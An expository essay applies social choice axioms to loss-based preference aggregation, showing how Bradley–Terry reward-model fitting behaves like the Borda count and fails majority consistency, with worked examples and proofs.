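# Fairness and consistency axioms for rules that aggregate preferences by minimising a loss

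## How fitting a model to preferences becomes a voting rule

Social choice theory studies rules that turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. Its classical subjects are elections and committees, where voters submit rankings and a published procedure produces a result. Much preference aggregation now involves collecting comparisons ("this answer is better than that one"), fitting a statistical model that gives every option a score, and ordering the options by score. Developers of language models do this when they train a reward model, a function that scores each possible response and is used to steer the language model's further training. The fitting procedure acts as a voting rule because it turns people's comparisons into a collective ranking and determines whose view prevails where they disagree.

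Five people each rank three draft answers, a, b and c. Three of them rank the answers a, b, c from best to worst, and the other two rank them b, c, a. An analyst looks for three scores that fit the fifteen resulting pairwise comparisons as closely as possible, under a model in which a wider gap between two scores predicts a more lopsided vote. Only the gaps matter, so the analyst can set a's score to 0. Under the most common model, Bradley–Terry, the best-fitting scores are then about 0.31 for b and −1.24 for c.

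| Comparison | Actual vote | Share of votes under the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3 of 5 (60%) | 42% |
| a over c | 3 of 5 (60%) | 78% |
| b over c | 5 of 5 (100%) | 82% |

The collective ranking is b, a, c, although three of the five people prefer a to b. Scores lie on a line, so the gap between a and c must equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. If a narrowly beats b and b always beats c, then a should nearly always beat c, but two of the five people prefer c to a. No set of scores matches all three pairwise votes, and the closest one places b above a despite the narrow majority for a.

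### The loss formula

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, write the quantity that such a fit minimises as

L(r) = Σ n(a≻b) · ℓ(r(b) − r(a)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of distinct alternatives, so that each pair appears twice, once in each direction. An alternative is anything that voters rank: a candidate, a paper, a model response. The count n(a≻b) is the number of voters who prefer a to b. The function r, the reward function, gives each alternative its score, and r(b) − r(a) is the amount by which the scores contradict those voters; it is positive when b scores higher. The loss function ℓ turns that amount into a penalty, normally one that grows with the contradiction. A loss-based rule outputs the r with the smallest total. In the example the smallest total is 8.39, and no scores with a level with b or above it get below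 8.47, so the majority for a loses by very little.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each written principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a voter that prefers whichever response better satisfies it.

The Bradley–Terry model is the special case ℓ(x) = ln(1 + exp(x)). Statisticians usually present it as a model of probabilities, and three lines connect the two descriptions:

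Pr(a≻b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

likelihood of all the comparisons = Π Pr(a≻b)^n(a≻b)

−ln(likelihood) = Σ n(a≻b) · ln(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

The last line is the total loss, so the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable (the maximum-likelihood scores) also minimise the loss. Other choices of ℓ, such as exp(x), give other rules without changing the rest of the formula.

Bradley–Terry is a random utility model, in which each alternative has a fixed utility, a voter perceives it with random noise, and the voter reports whichever alternative looks better at that moment. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, write the probability that a beats b as F(r(a) − r(b)), where F increases from 0 to 1 and depends on the noise. Normally distributed noise makes F the cumulative normal curve and gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, while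 the logistic curve gives Bradley–Terry. By the same three-line derivation, maximum-likelihood fitting of any of these models is a loss-based rule with ℓ(x) = −ln F(−x).

If some alternative never loses a comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so it has no finite best score. Ge and colleagues therefore accept any ranking that can come from scores whose fit is arbitrarily close to optimal.

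### Which scores the fit may choose from

The formula does not specify what kind of function r may be, and most of the later results depend on that choice. The most permissive design gives every alternative its own free score, as in the example. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a kidney-exchange study in which Freedman and colleagues asked online workers which of two patients should receive a kidney, then pooled the answers and fitted one Bradley–Terry score to each patient profile. When all voters compare all pairs, this design yields the same ranking as the Borda count, which orders alternatives by the number of comparisons they win.

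If each alternative's score is fitted freely, an alternative that nobody has compared gets no useful score, yet a reward model has to score responses that did not exist when the voters were asked. Reward models therefore usually describe each alternative by a list of numerical features and compute r from them. In the simplest version r is linear, which means that the fit chooses one weight per feature and an alternative's score is the weighted sum of its features. This makes some rankings impossible. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the smallest case, which has three alternatives and a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks the alternatives from the highest value to the lowest and a negative weight reverses that order, so a linear reward function can produce only two of the six possible rankings. Ge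 and colleagues call a ranking feasible if some choice of weights produces it without ties.

A designer can also fit a separate model to each voter and then combine the models. Noothigattu and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues did this with a food-rescue charity. They fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model to each stakeholder's judgements about which organisation should receive a donation, used each model to predict that stakeholder's preferences, and applied the Borda count to the predictions. The fitting only estimates what each person thinks, and an explicit voting rule resolves disagreements between people. Fitting one model to everyone's pooled answers requires fewer answers from each person, but it merges estimation and voting into one step.

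### Four requirements

Social choice theorists judge rules by axioms, properties that a rule should have whatever the voters happen to think.

Pareto optimality (PO) requires the collective ranking to place a above b if every voter prefers a to b. If the voters are principles, a response that is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another must get the higher reward. When the data are loose comparisons instead of full rankings, Noothigattu and colleagues apply PO only if a beats b more often than it loses to b and also has more wins and fewer losses than b against every third alternative. They reject a simpler version, which would require a to score at least as high as b whenever a has beaten b and never lost to it. If a beats b a hundred times, b beats c once and c beats a once, that version would force all three scores to be equal despite a's hundred wins over b.

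Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) requires a rule to output the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the rule is able to output it. In the five-person example, the majority prefers a to b, a to c and b to c, so PMC requires the ranking a, b, c. The Bradley–Terry fit violates this requirement.

The "if" matters because majorities can contradict one another. Suppose three voters hold the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Every ranking of the three alternatives contradicts at least one of these majorities, although each voter is consistent. The marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. When one occurs, PMC requires nothing, and Bradley–Terry gives the three alternatives equal scores. The clause about what the rule can output also matters, because when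 the model uses features, the majority's ranking may not be feasible.

Monotonicity means that extra support never hurts an alternative. Some familiar rules violate it. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, gives an example for plurality with a run-off, where the two alternatives with the most first places go to a second round. At first, c beats a 17 to 8 in the run-off. Then two voters move c up their rankings, which puts b in the run-off instead of a, and c loses to b 13 to 12. The exact form of the axiom depends on what the rule outputs. Noothigattu and colleagues use a strong form, in which an additional a-over-b comparison may not lower a's score relative to any alternative, nor raise b's. For rules that output probabilities, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines monotonicity to mean that an alternative may not become less likely when it rises in someone's ranking.

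Separability requires that if two groups of voters, taken separately, yield the same ranking, the combined group yields it too. The Borda count satisfies this because wins add up. If a leads b by 6 wins to 5 in one town and by 9 to 7 in another, it leads by 15 to 12 overall. Noothigattu and colleagues apply the requirement to each pair on its own, which is stricter because the two groups need only agree about a and b. Total losses also add up, so if two groups yield identical scores, the merged group yields those scores too. But two groups can reach the same ranking through different scores, and then adding their losses doesn't guarantee that the merged group will yield that ranking.

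### Noisy readings or real disagreement

The older of two reasons for accepting a rule of this kind is statistical and goes back to Condorcet, who supposed that a true ranking exists and that votes are imperfect readings of it. In this model, each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half, and all judgments are independent. Grossi, following a 1988 paper by Young, derives the most probable true ranking from these assumptions. A ballot that disagrees with the true ranking on d pairs has a probability proportional to ((1−p)/p)^d. Multiplying these probabilities over voters adds the exponents, so the most probable true ranking is the one with the fewest total disagreements. The Kemeny rule chooses this ranking. It satisfies PMC because a ranking that sides with the majority on every pair has the fewest disagreements on every pair.

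On the five-person example, the Kemeny rule picks the ranking a, b, c, which has 4 disagreements with the ballots, compared with 5 for b, a, c. Bradley–Terry picks b, a, c. Both are maximum-likelihood estimates from the same ballots, and they differ only in their assumptions about noise. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) criticises Condorcet's model for using the same probability p of a correct comparison for every pair, which ignores how strongly people prefer one alternative to another. Random utility models let this probability depend on the gap in utility between the two alternatives. Grossi shows that the Borda count is the best estimator of the true winner under another noise assumption. Choosing a rule on statistical grounds therefore requires defending a particular account of how voters err.

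Treating disagreement as error also assumes that there is a correct answer. Two workers who disagree about which patient should receive a kidney may both have read the case correctly but weigh things differently. Ge and colleagues argue that much of AI alignment is like this, and that the axiomatic approach, which rose to prominence with Kenneth Arrow's work around 1950, suits it better. Researchers who use that approach accept disagreement as legitimate and examine whether the rule handles it reasonably. Noothigattu and colleagues see a use for axioms even in statistical work. They argue that a random utility model describes one decision maker with imprecise perception, so pooling many people's answers already departs from the model. A rule that satisfies the standard axioms is at least somewhat protected when its statistical assumptions fail.

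### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem is the classic statement that no rule can have every attractive property. It concerns rules that accept any combination of voters' rankings, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* calls Unrestricted Domain, and return one collective ranking, possibly with ties. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the collective order of any two alternatives to depend only on how each voter orders those two. With finitely many voters and at least three alternatives, any such rule that satisfies both PO and IIA is a dictatorship, meaning that the collective ranking always copies one particular voter's.

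The proof in Grossi's notes uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer x to y, the collective ranking places x above y, whatever the other voters prefer. By PO, the group of all voters is decisive. PO and IIA together imply that, for any group, either it or the rest of the electorate is decisive, but not both. Suppose two groups are decisive but their overlap is not, so the voters outside the overlap are decisive. There are then ballots for which the first group forces x above y, the second forces y above z, and the voters outside the overlap force z above x. A ranking cannot contain this cycle, so the overlap must be decisive. Repeatedly taking overlaps shrinks the decisive group to a single voter.

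A loss-based rule that counts all voters equally has no dictator, so it must fail PO, IIA or unrestricted domain. Bradley–Terry with free scores fails IIA, as the five-person example shows. If the two voters who ranked the answers b, c, a switch to b, a, c, then c loses every comparison and its score falls without limit. The gap between a and b settles at ln(3/2), about 0.41, in a's favour. This reverses the collective order of a and b, even though no voter has changed how they rank those two.

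Arrow's theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking, so it no longer applies directly if every voter's ranking has to come from a linear function of the features. In Nasipuri and colleagues' case with one feature and two feasible rankings, a simple majority vote among an odd number of people satisfies PO and IIA without a dictator. But the output ranking must also come from a linear function, and Ge and colleagues proved that a linear reward function fitted to everyone's comparisons can violate PO.

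## Bradley–Terry with a free score for each alternative

A linear reward function can violate Pareto optimality (PO) because the features limit which scores it can give. With free scores, and with every voter comparing every pair, Bradley–Terry ranks the alternatives by Borda count, so known results about Borda also apply to the fit. If all voters prefer one alternative to another, the fit ranks it higher, but this can fail when only a large majority prefers it.

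### Why the fitted scores follow total wins

At the minimum of the loss, a small change to any single score no longer helps. The derivative of ln(1 + exp(x)) is the logistic curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1. Since all n voters compare each pair, n(j≻k) = n − n(k≻j). These facts reduce the derivative of the total loss with respect to the score of alternative k to

Σ [n · σ(r(k) − r(j)) − n(k≻j)],

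where the sum runs over all the other alternatives j. At the best-fitting scores this is zero for every k, so

Σ n(k≻j) = Σ n · σ(r(k) − r(j)).

The left side is the number of comparisons that k won, and the right side is the number that the fitted model predicts for it. In the five-person example, a won 6 comparisons, 3 against b and 3 against c. The model predicts about 2.1 wins against b and 3.9 against c, which differ from the actual counts but also sum to 6.

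Suppose i has a higher fitted score than j. The model then predicts more wins for i than for j against any third alternative, and it predicts that i wins more than half of their comparisons with each other. So i has the higher predicted total, and since predicted totals equal actual totals, i won more comparisons. Equal scores mean equal totals. The scores therefore rank the alternatives by total wins, which is the Borda count.

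Hollender and Kraiczy credit this equivalence to Anderson and colleagues (2009) and to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The derivation above follows Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a language model against a reward model.) The derivation requires voters to compare every pair the same number of times, n. It also uses σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, so it doesn't apply to the Thurstone–Mosteller loss or to exp(x).

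The derivation also assumes that best-fitting finite scores exist, and they don't if some alternative wins every comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty, (λ/2) Σ r(a)² with λ > 0, which guarantees exactly one minimum. The penalty adds a multiple of r(k) to the predicted side of the equation for k. That side still rises with r(k), so the ranking still follows total wins.

### What the fit averages over

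Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the result for any "hidden context", their term for whatever influences a comparison but isn't an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is hidden context when developers pool everyone's answers. The annotator's instruction is also hidden context in a public dataset from Anthropic that mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. Whatever the hidden context, Bradley–Terry ranks each response by its average share of comparisons won.

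Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. With invented numbers, suppose 80% of users prefer the other content by 1 unit of benefit and 20% prefer the grant information by 10 units. The grant information then has the higher average benefit, by 1.2 units, but Bradley–Terry scores the other content higher by ln 4, about 1.39, because it wins 80% of the comparisons. With only two alternatives, the Borda count is a majority vote, so the complaint here is that the majority prevails too easily. No rule could fix this from the comparisons alone, because they don't record how much each user cares.

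As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. On the mixed Anthropic data, they used this method to detect that annotators had judged by conflicting criteria. When they favoured responses with less uncertain scores, the reward model chose "jailbroken" responses (harmful ones obtained by tricking the model) much less often. A developer can use the method to find hidden disagreement, but still has to decide whose preference should prevail.

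### Unanimity and the exchange argument

PO follows from the Borda count. If all n voters prefer a to b, then a has n wins against b, and b has none against a. Every voter who prefers b to some third alternative also prefers a to it, so a has at least as many wins as b against each other alternative. The total for a is therefore higher by at least n.

There is another proof, by exchange, which doesn't mention the Borda count and works for any loss function ℓ that rises with its argument. Suppose that all voters prefer a to b, but that the best-fitting scores put b higher. Exchange the two scores and leave the rest alone. On the pair itself the old scores contradicted all n voters and the new ones contradict nobody, so the loss falls. For each third alternative c, the loss falls by

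[n(a≻c) − n(b≻c)] · [ℓ(r(c) − r(a)) − ℓ(r(c) − r(b))] + [n(c≻b) − n(c≻a)] · [ℓ(r(b) − r(c)) − ℓ(r(a) − r(c))],

where r stands for the old scores. None of the four brackets is negative: a has at least as good a record against c as b has, and b had the higher score. The total loss therefore falls, which is impossible if the old scores were the best. The squared penalty doesn't disturb the argument, because exchanging two scores leaves the sum of squares as it was.

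The remaining case is a tie. If a and b had equal scores, raising a's score slightly and lowering b's by the same amount would reduce the loss, provided that ℓ has a positive slope at zero, as the Bradley–Terry loss does.

In the five-person example, everyone prefers b to c, and exchanging their fitted scores raises the loss from 8.39 to about 16.1. All of the increase comes from the five b-over-c votes. The comparisons with a contribute the same total loss either way, because b and c each beat a twice.

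This argument depends on being able to exchange the two scores while the others stay fixed. When scores come from features, there may be no weights that do this. But Hollender and Kraiczy point out that if three alternatives are described by two features and don't lie on one line, their score differences can take any combination of values, so any finite best fit to complete comparisons of those three satisfies PO. The argument no longer applies when there are more alternatives than the features can score independently.

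### How large a majority the fit can overrule

The win counts behind the five-person example are these.

| Alternative | Wins over a | Wins over b | Wins over c | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| b | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| c | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

Alternative a beats both of the others 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each rival. It is also the first choice of three of the five voters. The fit still ranks b first, because b's five wins over c count for more than its narrow loss to a. PMC therefore fails, and so do two requirements that look weaker. Condorcet consistency requires a Condorcet winner to come first, and majority consistency requires the first choice of more than half the voters to come first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same profile, with colours in place of letters, and calls the result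 counterintuitive.

Even when a majority larger than three to two puts a first, the fit can rank b above a if there are enough alternatives. Suppose that 100 people rank ten alternatives, and that 89 of them put a first and b second, while the other 11 put b first and a last. Then a has 89 × 9 = 801 pairwise wins and b has 89 × 8 + 11 × 9 = 811, so the fit ranks b first even though 89% of the voters think a is the best. In general, with m alternatives and rankings of this form, b comes out ahead whenever the share of voters who favour a is below (m − 1)/m.

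Here b may be a reasonable choice, since nobody in that example ranks b lower than second, while 11 people rank a last. A committee that wanted to avoid upsetting anyone might well choose b. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that, because the Borda count favours broadly acceptable alternatives, language models that feel like "the safe average" may owe some of that character to the loss function and not only to deliberate safety training. This is a prediction from the theory, and it is hard to test because developers also train for caution directly.

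The Borda count has no direct evidence of how strongly anyone feels, which weakens this defence. It counts the alternatives between a and b on each ballot and treats a larger number as a stronger preference. In the five-person example, the two voters who prefer b happen to rank c between a and b, while the three who prefer a rank nothing between them. Removing c leaves only the 3-to-2 vote, so a moves into first place. Moving c to the bottom of those two voters' ballots had the same effect.

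The order of a and b therefore depends on whether c is on the list, which is a second way for independence of irrelevant alternatives to fail. For a reward model, the list is the set of responses the developer sampled for comparison, so including a response that nobody would choose can reverse the order of two others.

Voters can exploit the same weakness. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the example, if two of the three people who favour a falsely report a, c, b instead of a, b, c, then b drops to 5 wins, c rises to 4, and a comes first with 6. This happens even though nobody changes how they report a compared with b or c.

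### One annotator for each comparison

Xiao and colleagues ask why reward models trained with Bradley–Terry work well in practice even though the rule behind them fails nearly every majority axiom. They answer that the failures require several people to compare the same pair, which developers seldom pay for. They assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses to a prompt. Different annotators may label different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle, even when they all come from one person.

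Each pair then yields a single win, and a response's total is the number of other responses it beat. A response that won all its comparisons has the highest total, so the fit ranks it first. If the labels agree with some ranking of m responses, the totals are m − 1, m − 2 and so on down to 0, and the fit reproduces that ranking. Bradley–Terry therefore satisfies both PMC and Condorcet consistency on data of this kind.

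PO, however, now fails. With one label per pair, every comparison is trivially unanimous, so PO would require the fit to agree with every label. No ranking can do this if the labels are a over b, b over c and c over a. Xiao and colleagues consider this failure minor because no rule could do better with cyclic labels, and that seems right.

A more serious difficulty is that, with one label per pair, the "majority" in their theorem is one person. The theorem guarantees that the fit will respect the labels when they are consistent, but it guarantees nothing about the population the annotators came from. Suppose the developer draws one of the five people at random, separately for each pair, to supply the label. Everyone prefers b to c, so only the two comparisons with a are in doubt.

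| Labels drawn | Probability | Top of the fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| a over b, a over c | 36% | a |
| b over a, a over c | 24% | b |
| b over a, c over a | 16% | b |
| a over b, c over a | 24% | three-way tie |

The fit puts b alone at the top 40% of the time and a only 36%, even though a is the majority's favourite. All these outcomes are consistent with the theorem. If one randomly chosen person labels all three pairs, a comes first 60% of the time, but the fit then just copies that person's ranking.

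A real reward model makes the problem worse in one respect, because it shares its parameters across many prompts. To the extent that it treats similar prompts alike, it averages the single labels attached to them. On average, a wins 1.2 comparisons per prompt and b wins 1.4, which are again the Borda totals divided by five.

The cost argument for assuming one annotator per comparison is reasonable, since a second would double the bill, but there is little other evidence for the assumption. Xiao and colleagues cite a description of OpenAI's procedure by Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in which an annotator ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. They allow cycles because they know of no requirement that the annotator give a strict ranking. But a person who does rank the responses can't produce a cycle, and in that case the theorem shows only that the fit reproduces the annotator's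 ranking. They call their paper primarily theoretical, and they support its explanation of RLHF's success with this argument about labelling, not with an experiment. They also concede that it is "largely incidental" that RLHF satisfies PMC and Condorcet consistency in practice, a by-product of tight annotation budgets.

The theorem also applies only if the labels are consistent, or at least if one response wins every comparison. If labels were set by coin flips, consistency would quickly become rare. With four responses, 24 of the 64 possible sets of labels agree with a ranking, and with nine responses, about five in a million do. Real annotators are far more consistent than coin flips, so the true figures are surely much higher, but they must fall as the number of responses grows. Xiao and colleagues cite a result of Liu and colleagues (2025) that majority votes among as few as three annotators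 become almost certain to contain a cycle as the number of responses increases. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the result in terms of a growing pool of annotators instead, but more annotators can't be enough by themselves, because two responses never form a cycle however many people vote.

A simpler answer to the puzzle may be that annotators mostly agree about which responses are better. In that case, the Borda count and the majority will mostly agree as well, and a rule can perform well on average while failing in the contested cases. So good overall performance is compatible with either explanation.

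### Replacing the votes with majority verdicts

For developers who do collect several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose a change to the loss. Instead of entering every vote, the analyst enters each pair once, with the majority's choice as the label:

L(r) = Σ 1[a majority prefers a to b] · ln(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))),

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each pair again carries the same total weight, so the derivation for the Borda count applies unchanged, except that a "win" is now a majority victory over another alternative. Ranking by the number of such victories is the Copeland rule. In the five-person example a has two victories, b has one and c has none, so the order is a, b, c, as PMC requires.

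When rankings are complete and there are no tied votes, the modified fit satisfies PMC, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency. It also satisfies PO, because if everyone prefers a to b, then a defeats b and every alternative that b defeats. By Arrow's theorem, it must still violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. The PO guarantee again depends on free scores. It fails for the same loss with linear rewards, which Ge and colleagues had already studied.

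Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation is that their method needs many more annotators. With one label per pair, their loss is identical to the ordinary one, so it changes nothing for the datasets they have in mind. The loss also ignores the size of each majority, treating a vote of 51 to 49 the same as a vote of 100 to 0. When the majority verdicts form a consistent ranking, the best-fitting gaps between scores are infinite. The ranking is then correct by majority standards, but the scores don't show how divided the voters were.

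### Matching the shares of the vote

That loss of information matters in the last part of Xiao and colleagues' paper, where they ask whether a ranking is the right thing to want from a language model, which generates responses with certain probabilities. They convert scores to probabilities by making p(a) proportional to exp(r(a)), and propose three axioms for these probabilities.

Preference matching applies when some set of probabilities reproduces every pairwise vote, so that p(a)/(p(a) + p(b)) equals the share of voters who prefer a to b, and it requires the rule to return those probabilities. If three people prefer one response and two prefer another, the model should produce them 60% and 40% of the time. With the fit to majority verdicts, it would produce the first response every time. Such probabilities exist exactly when the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and the ordinary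 fit then recovers them. So fitting to majority verdicts restores majority consistency but loses preference matching, which the ordinary fit satisfies.

Preference equivalence requires equal probabilities for alternatives that have symmetrical roles in the profile, as all three do in Condorcet's cycle. Bradley–Terry also satisfies this axiom, because symmetrical alternatives win the same number of comparisons.

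Group preference matching is meant for votes that no single Bradley–Terry model can reproduce. The voters are divided into groups that a Bradley–Terry model does fit, and the rule must return the average of the groups' matching probabilities, weighted by group size. Xiao and colleagues show that the ordinary fit fails to do so for some profiles. They also claim that the average is the same however the voters are divided, which seems wrong. If two voters have the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a, then as a single group they split evenly on every pair, so the matching probabilities are one third each. If each voter is a separate group, all of a group's probability goes to its voter's first choice, and the average is one half for a, zero for b and one half for c. Both divisions meet the definition, since the proof that a suitable division always exists uses one-person groups. The published uniqueness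 proof assumes that a group's probabilities are the average of its members', which is false here. Without a rule for choosing the groups, the axiom doesn't determine a single answer.

In practice, Xiao and colleagues suggest approximating the target by each response's share of first-place rankings, which amounts to using one-person groups. The five-person example shows how much the three approaches differ.

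| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fitted to all votes | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Bradley–Terry fitted to majority verdicts | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shares of first places | 60% | 40% | 0% |

These figures assume that the language model reproduces the probabilities implied by the scores. A model trained only to maximise expected reward would instead produce the top-scoring response every time, which is b under the ordinary fit and a under the other two methods.

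## Random utility models when some pairs are compared more often

Bradley–Terry matches the Borda count only when voters compare every pair equally often, and few datasets outside elections meet this condition. Noothigattu and colleagues drop this assumption and work with counts, where n(a≻b) is the number of times a beat b, pooled over all respondents. A pair may have thousands of comparisons or none. Each alternative still has its own free score.

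Under Bradley–Terry, the best-fitting scores still reproduce each alternative's total wins. If N(k,j) is the number of comparisons between k and j, the condition at the minimum becomes

Σ n(k≻j) = Σ N(k,j) · σ(r(k) − r(j)).

But total wins no longer determine the order of the alternatives. An alternative may have few wins because voters rarely saw it, or many because voters mostly compared it with weak ones.

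### Asking one question more often

In the five-person example, Bradley–Terry returns b, a, c when the analyst asks everyone about each pair once. Now suppose the analyst asks everyone about a and b several times but about the other two pairs only once, and nobody changes an answer. With a's score fixed at 0, the fit changes as follows.

| Times each person compares a and b | Votes for a over b | Score of b | Score of c | Ranking |
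|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 5 | 0.31 | −1.24 | b, a, c |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 0 | −1.39 | a and b tie, then c |
| 3 | 9 of 15 | −0.12 | −1.45 | a, b, c |
| 10 | 30 of 50 | −0.31 | −1.55 | a, b, c |

The majority for a over b stays at 60% throughout, and the other two votes don't change. But the loss has one term per comparison, so a pair that voters compare three times counts three times as much. At first, the fit with the lowest loss contradicts the narrow vote between a and b. As voters compare that pair more often, contradicting it adds more to the loss, until the best fit contradicts one of the other two votes instead.

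None of this would happen if the votes fitted a Bradley–Terry model exactly. One set of scores would then match the vote share on every pair, and it would remain the best fit however the pairs were weighted. The number of comparisons per pair matters because the shares conflict, and it affects how the fit resolves those conflicts.

### Conditions on the noise, and when the scores are finite

The theorems cover any random utility model, where a beats b with probability F(r(a) − r(b)), as long as F(x) + F(−x) = 1. Most of the theorems also require F to be strictly increasing and strictly log-concave, meaning that the graph of ln F bends downwards everywhere. Since the loss is ℓ(x) = −ln F(−x), its graph then bends upwards, so the loss grows faster the more the scores contradict a comparison. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller meet all of these conditions.

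Whether a finite best fit exists depends on which alternatives have beaten which. Suppose some group of alternatives has beaten outsiders but has never lost to one. Raising the whole group's scores always improves the fit, however high they already are, so there is no best fit. The simplest such group is a single alternative that never loses. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a best fit exists exactly when there is no such group. To see why a best fit exists in that case, suppose the scores are spread very widely. Then there must be a large gap between two neighbouring scores, and some alternative below the gap has beaten one above it. The model gives that result such a low probability that setting all scores equal would fit the whole dataset better. The search can therefore stay within a bounded range.

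Uniqueness needs log-concavity and a dataset that doesn't split into parts with no comparisons between them. Under these conditions, if two sets of scores fitted equally well and differed by more than a constant added to every score, their average would fit better than either. If the dataset does split, all the scores in one part can be raised or lowered together without changing the fit, so the data don't determine how its members rank against the rest. For best-fitting scores to both exist and be unique, a chain of one or more wins must lead from every alternative to every other. Noothigattu and colleagues trace versions of this condition to Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957.

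The five-person example meets the condition although b always beats c, because c has beaten a and a has beaten b.

In a sparse dataset, an alternative's score can depend on very little data. If voters have compared an alternative with only one other, and each of the two has won at least once, the fitted gap between their scores exactly reproduces the vote shares for that pair. Under Bradley–Terry, a 60% share gives a gap of ln(3/2), about 0.41, regardless of the rest of the data.

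### A Pareto condition on counts

Noothigattu and colleagues call their version of PO "Pareto efficiency". It applies to a and b when

n(a≻b) > n(b≻a), and n(a≻x) > n(b≻x) and n(x≻a) < n(x≻b) for every other alternative x,

and it then requires r(a) ≥ r(b) in every best fit. Strictly increasing F is enough to guarantee this. The proof swaps the two scores, as in the exchange argument for complete votes, and doesn't need log-concavity.

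Unlike unanimity, the condition depends on totals in a dataset rather than on each person's preference, so it can apply when voters are nearly evenly split, provided a's record is slightly better everywhere. It can also fail to apply when voters are unanimous. In the five-person example, everyone prefers b to c, but the condition requires b to have a strictly better record against a, and b and c have identical ones (two wins and three losses each). This causes no problem, because the exchange argument also works with ties.

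The axiom covers fewer cases when some pairs are compared more often than others. One reviewer of the paper by Noothigattu and colleagues gave an example in which a beats b many times and loses once, a wins 99 of its 100 comparisons with x, and b wins only 10,000 of its 100,000 comparisons with x. Although a is clearly stronger, the axiom requires nothing because b has more wins over x. The reviewer suggested comparing shares or differences instead of raw counts.

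The fit would violate an axiom stated in shares, although such an axiom would be more natural. Suppose that 50 voters rank four alternatives a, b, d, c and another 50 rank them d, c, a, b. All 100 prefer a to b. The designer asks all the voters about three of the six pairs, and asks only two voters, one from each half, about the other three.

| Pair | Voters asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a and c | 100 | 50–50 |
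| b and d | 100 | 50–50 |
| d and c | 100 | 100–0 |
| a and b | 2 | 2–0 |
| a and d | 2 | 1–1 |
| b and c | 2 | 1–1 |

Bradley–Terry ranks these d, b, a, c and puts b about 3.0 above a. The heavily sampled pairs keep a's score close to c's and b's close to d's, and d is far above c, so b ends up far above a. The two direct votes for a are too few to matter. The fit reverses a unanimous preference even though the scores can vary freely, everyone answered honestly, each pair's vote share is the same as in a full vote, and a's share against each third alternative is as large as b's. If all 100 voters had compared all six pairs, a would have finished ln 3, about 1.10, ahead of b.

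This is consistent with the theorem, because b has 50 wins over d and a has one, but it limits the motivation for the axiom. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that if every voter's utility for a exceeds their utility for b, the pooled data will satisfy the condition with high probability as comparisons accumulate. That holds when comparisons accumulate evenly across pairs but can fail otherwise.

### Monotonicity and why it needs log-concavity

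Monotonicity compares two datasets with unique best fits that differ only in that the second has more a-over-b comparisons. It requires that, for every alternative x, r(a) − r(x) is at least as large in the second fit as in the first, and r(b) − r(x) is no larger. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the fit satisfies monotonicity whenever F is strictly increasing, log-concave and differentiable, and they regard this as their main result.

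With three alternatives, we can fix a's score at 0. Adding a-over-b comparisons can't raise b's best score, because if it did, the old scores would fit the enlarged dataset better than the new ones. For any given score of b, c's best score depends only on the comparisons involving c, so the added comparisons don't change it. When b's score falls, c's best score falls too, because the comparisons between b and c now pull c harder towards b. So neither b nor c rises relative to a.

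For more alternatives, suppose that some group gained on a. Everything outside the group stayed level with a or dropped relative to it, so the gaps between the group and those others widened. Moving the group up would not have improved the fit to the old data, and by log-concavity it helps even less when the gaps are wider. Returning the group to its old scores would therefore improve the new fit, which is a contradiction.

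Monotonicity can fail without log-concavity. Cauchy noise, which has very heavy tails, provides an example. Under this noise, once a result is surprising enough, its pull on the estimated utilities weakens as they move further apart. Suppose a has beaten b 99 times and lost once, a and c have 50 wins each against each other, and b and c have one each. Then b's estimated utility is far below the other two and pulls c very slightly below a. Another win for a over b moves b further down and weakens its pull on c, so a's lead over c shrinks by a tiny amount even though a won the added comparison.

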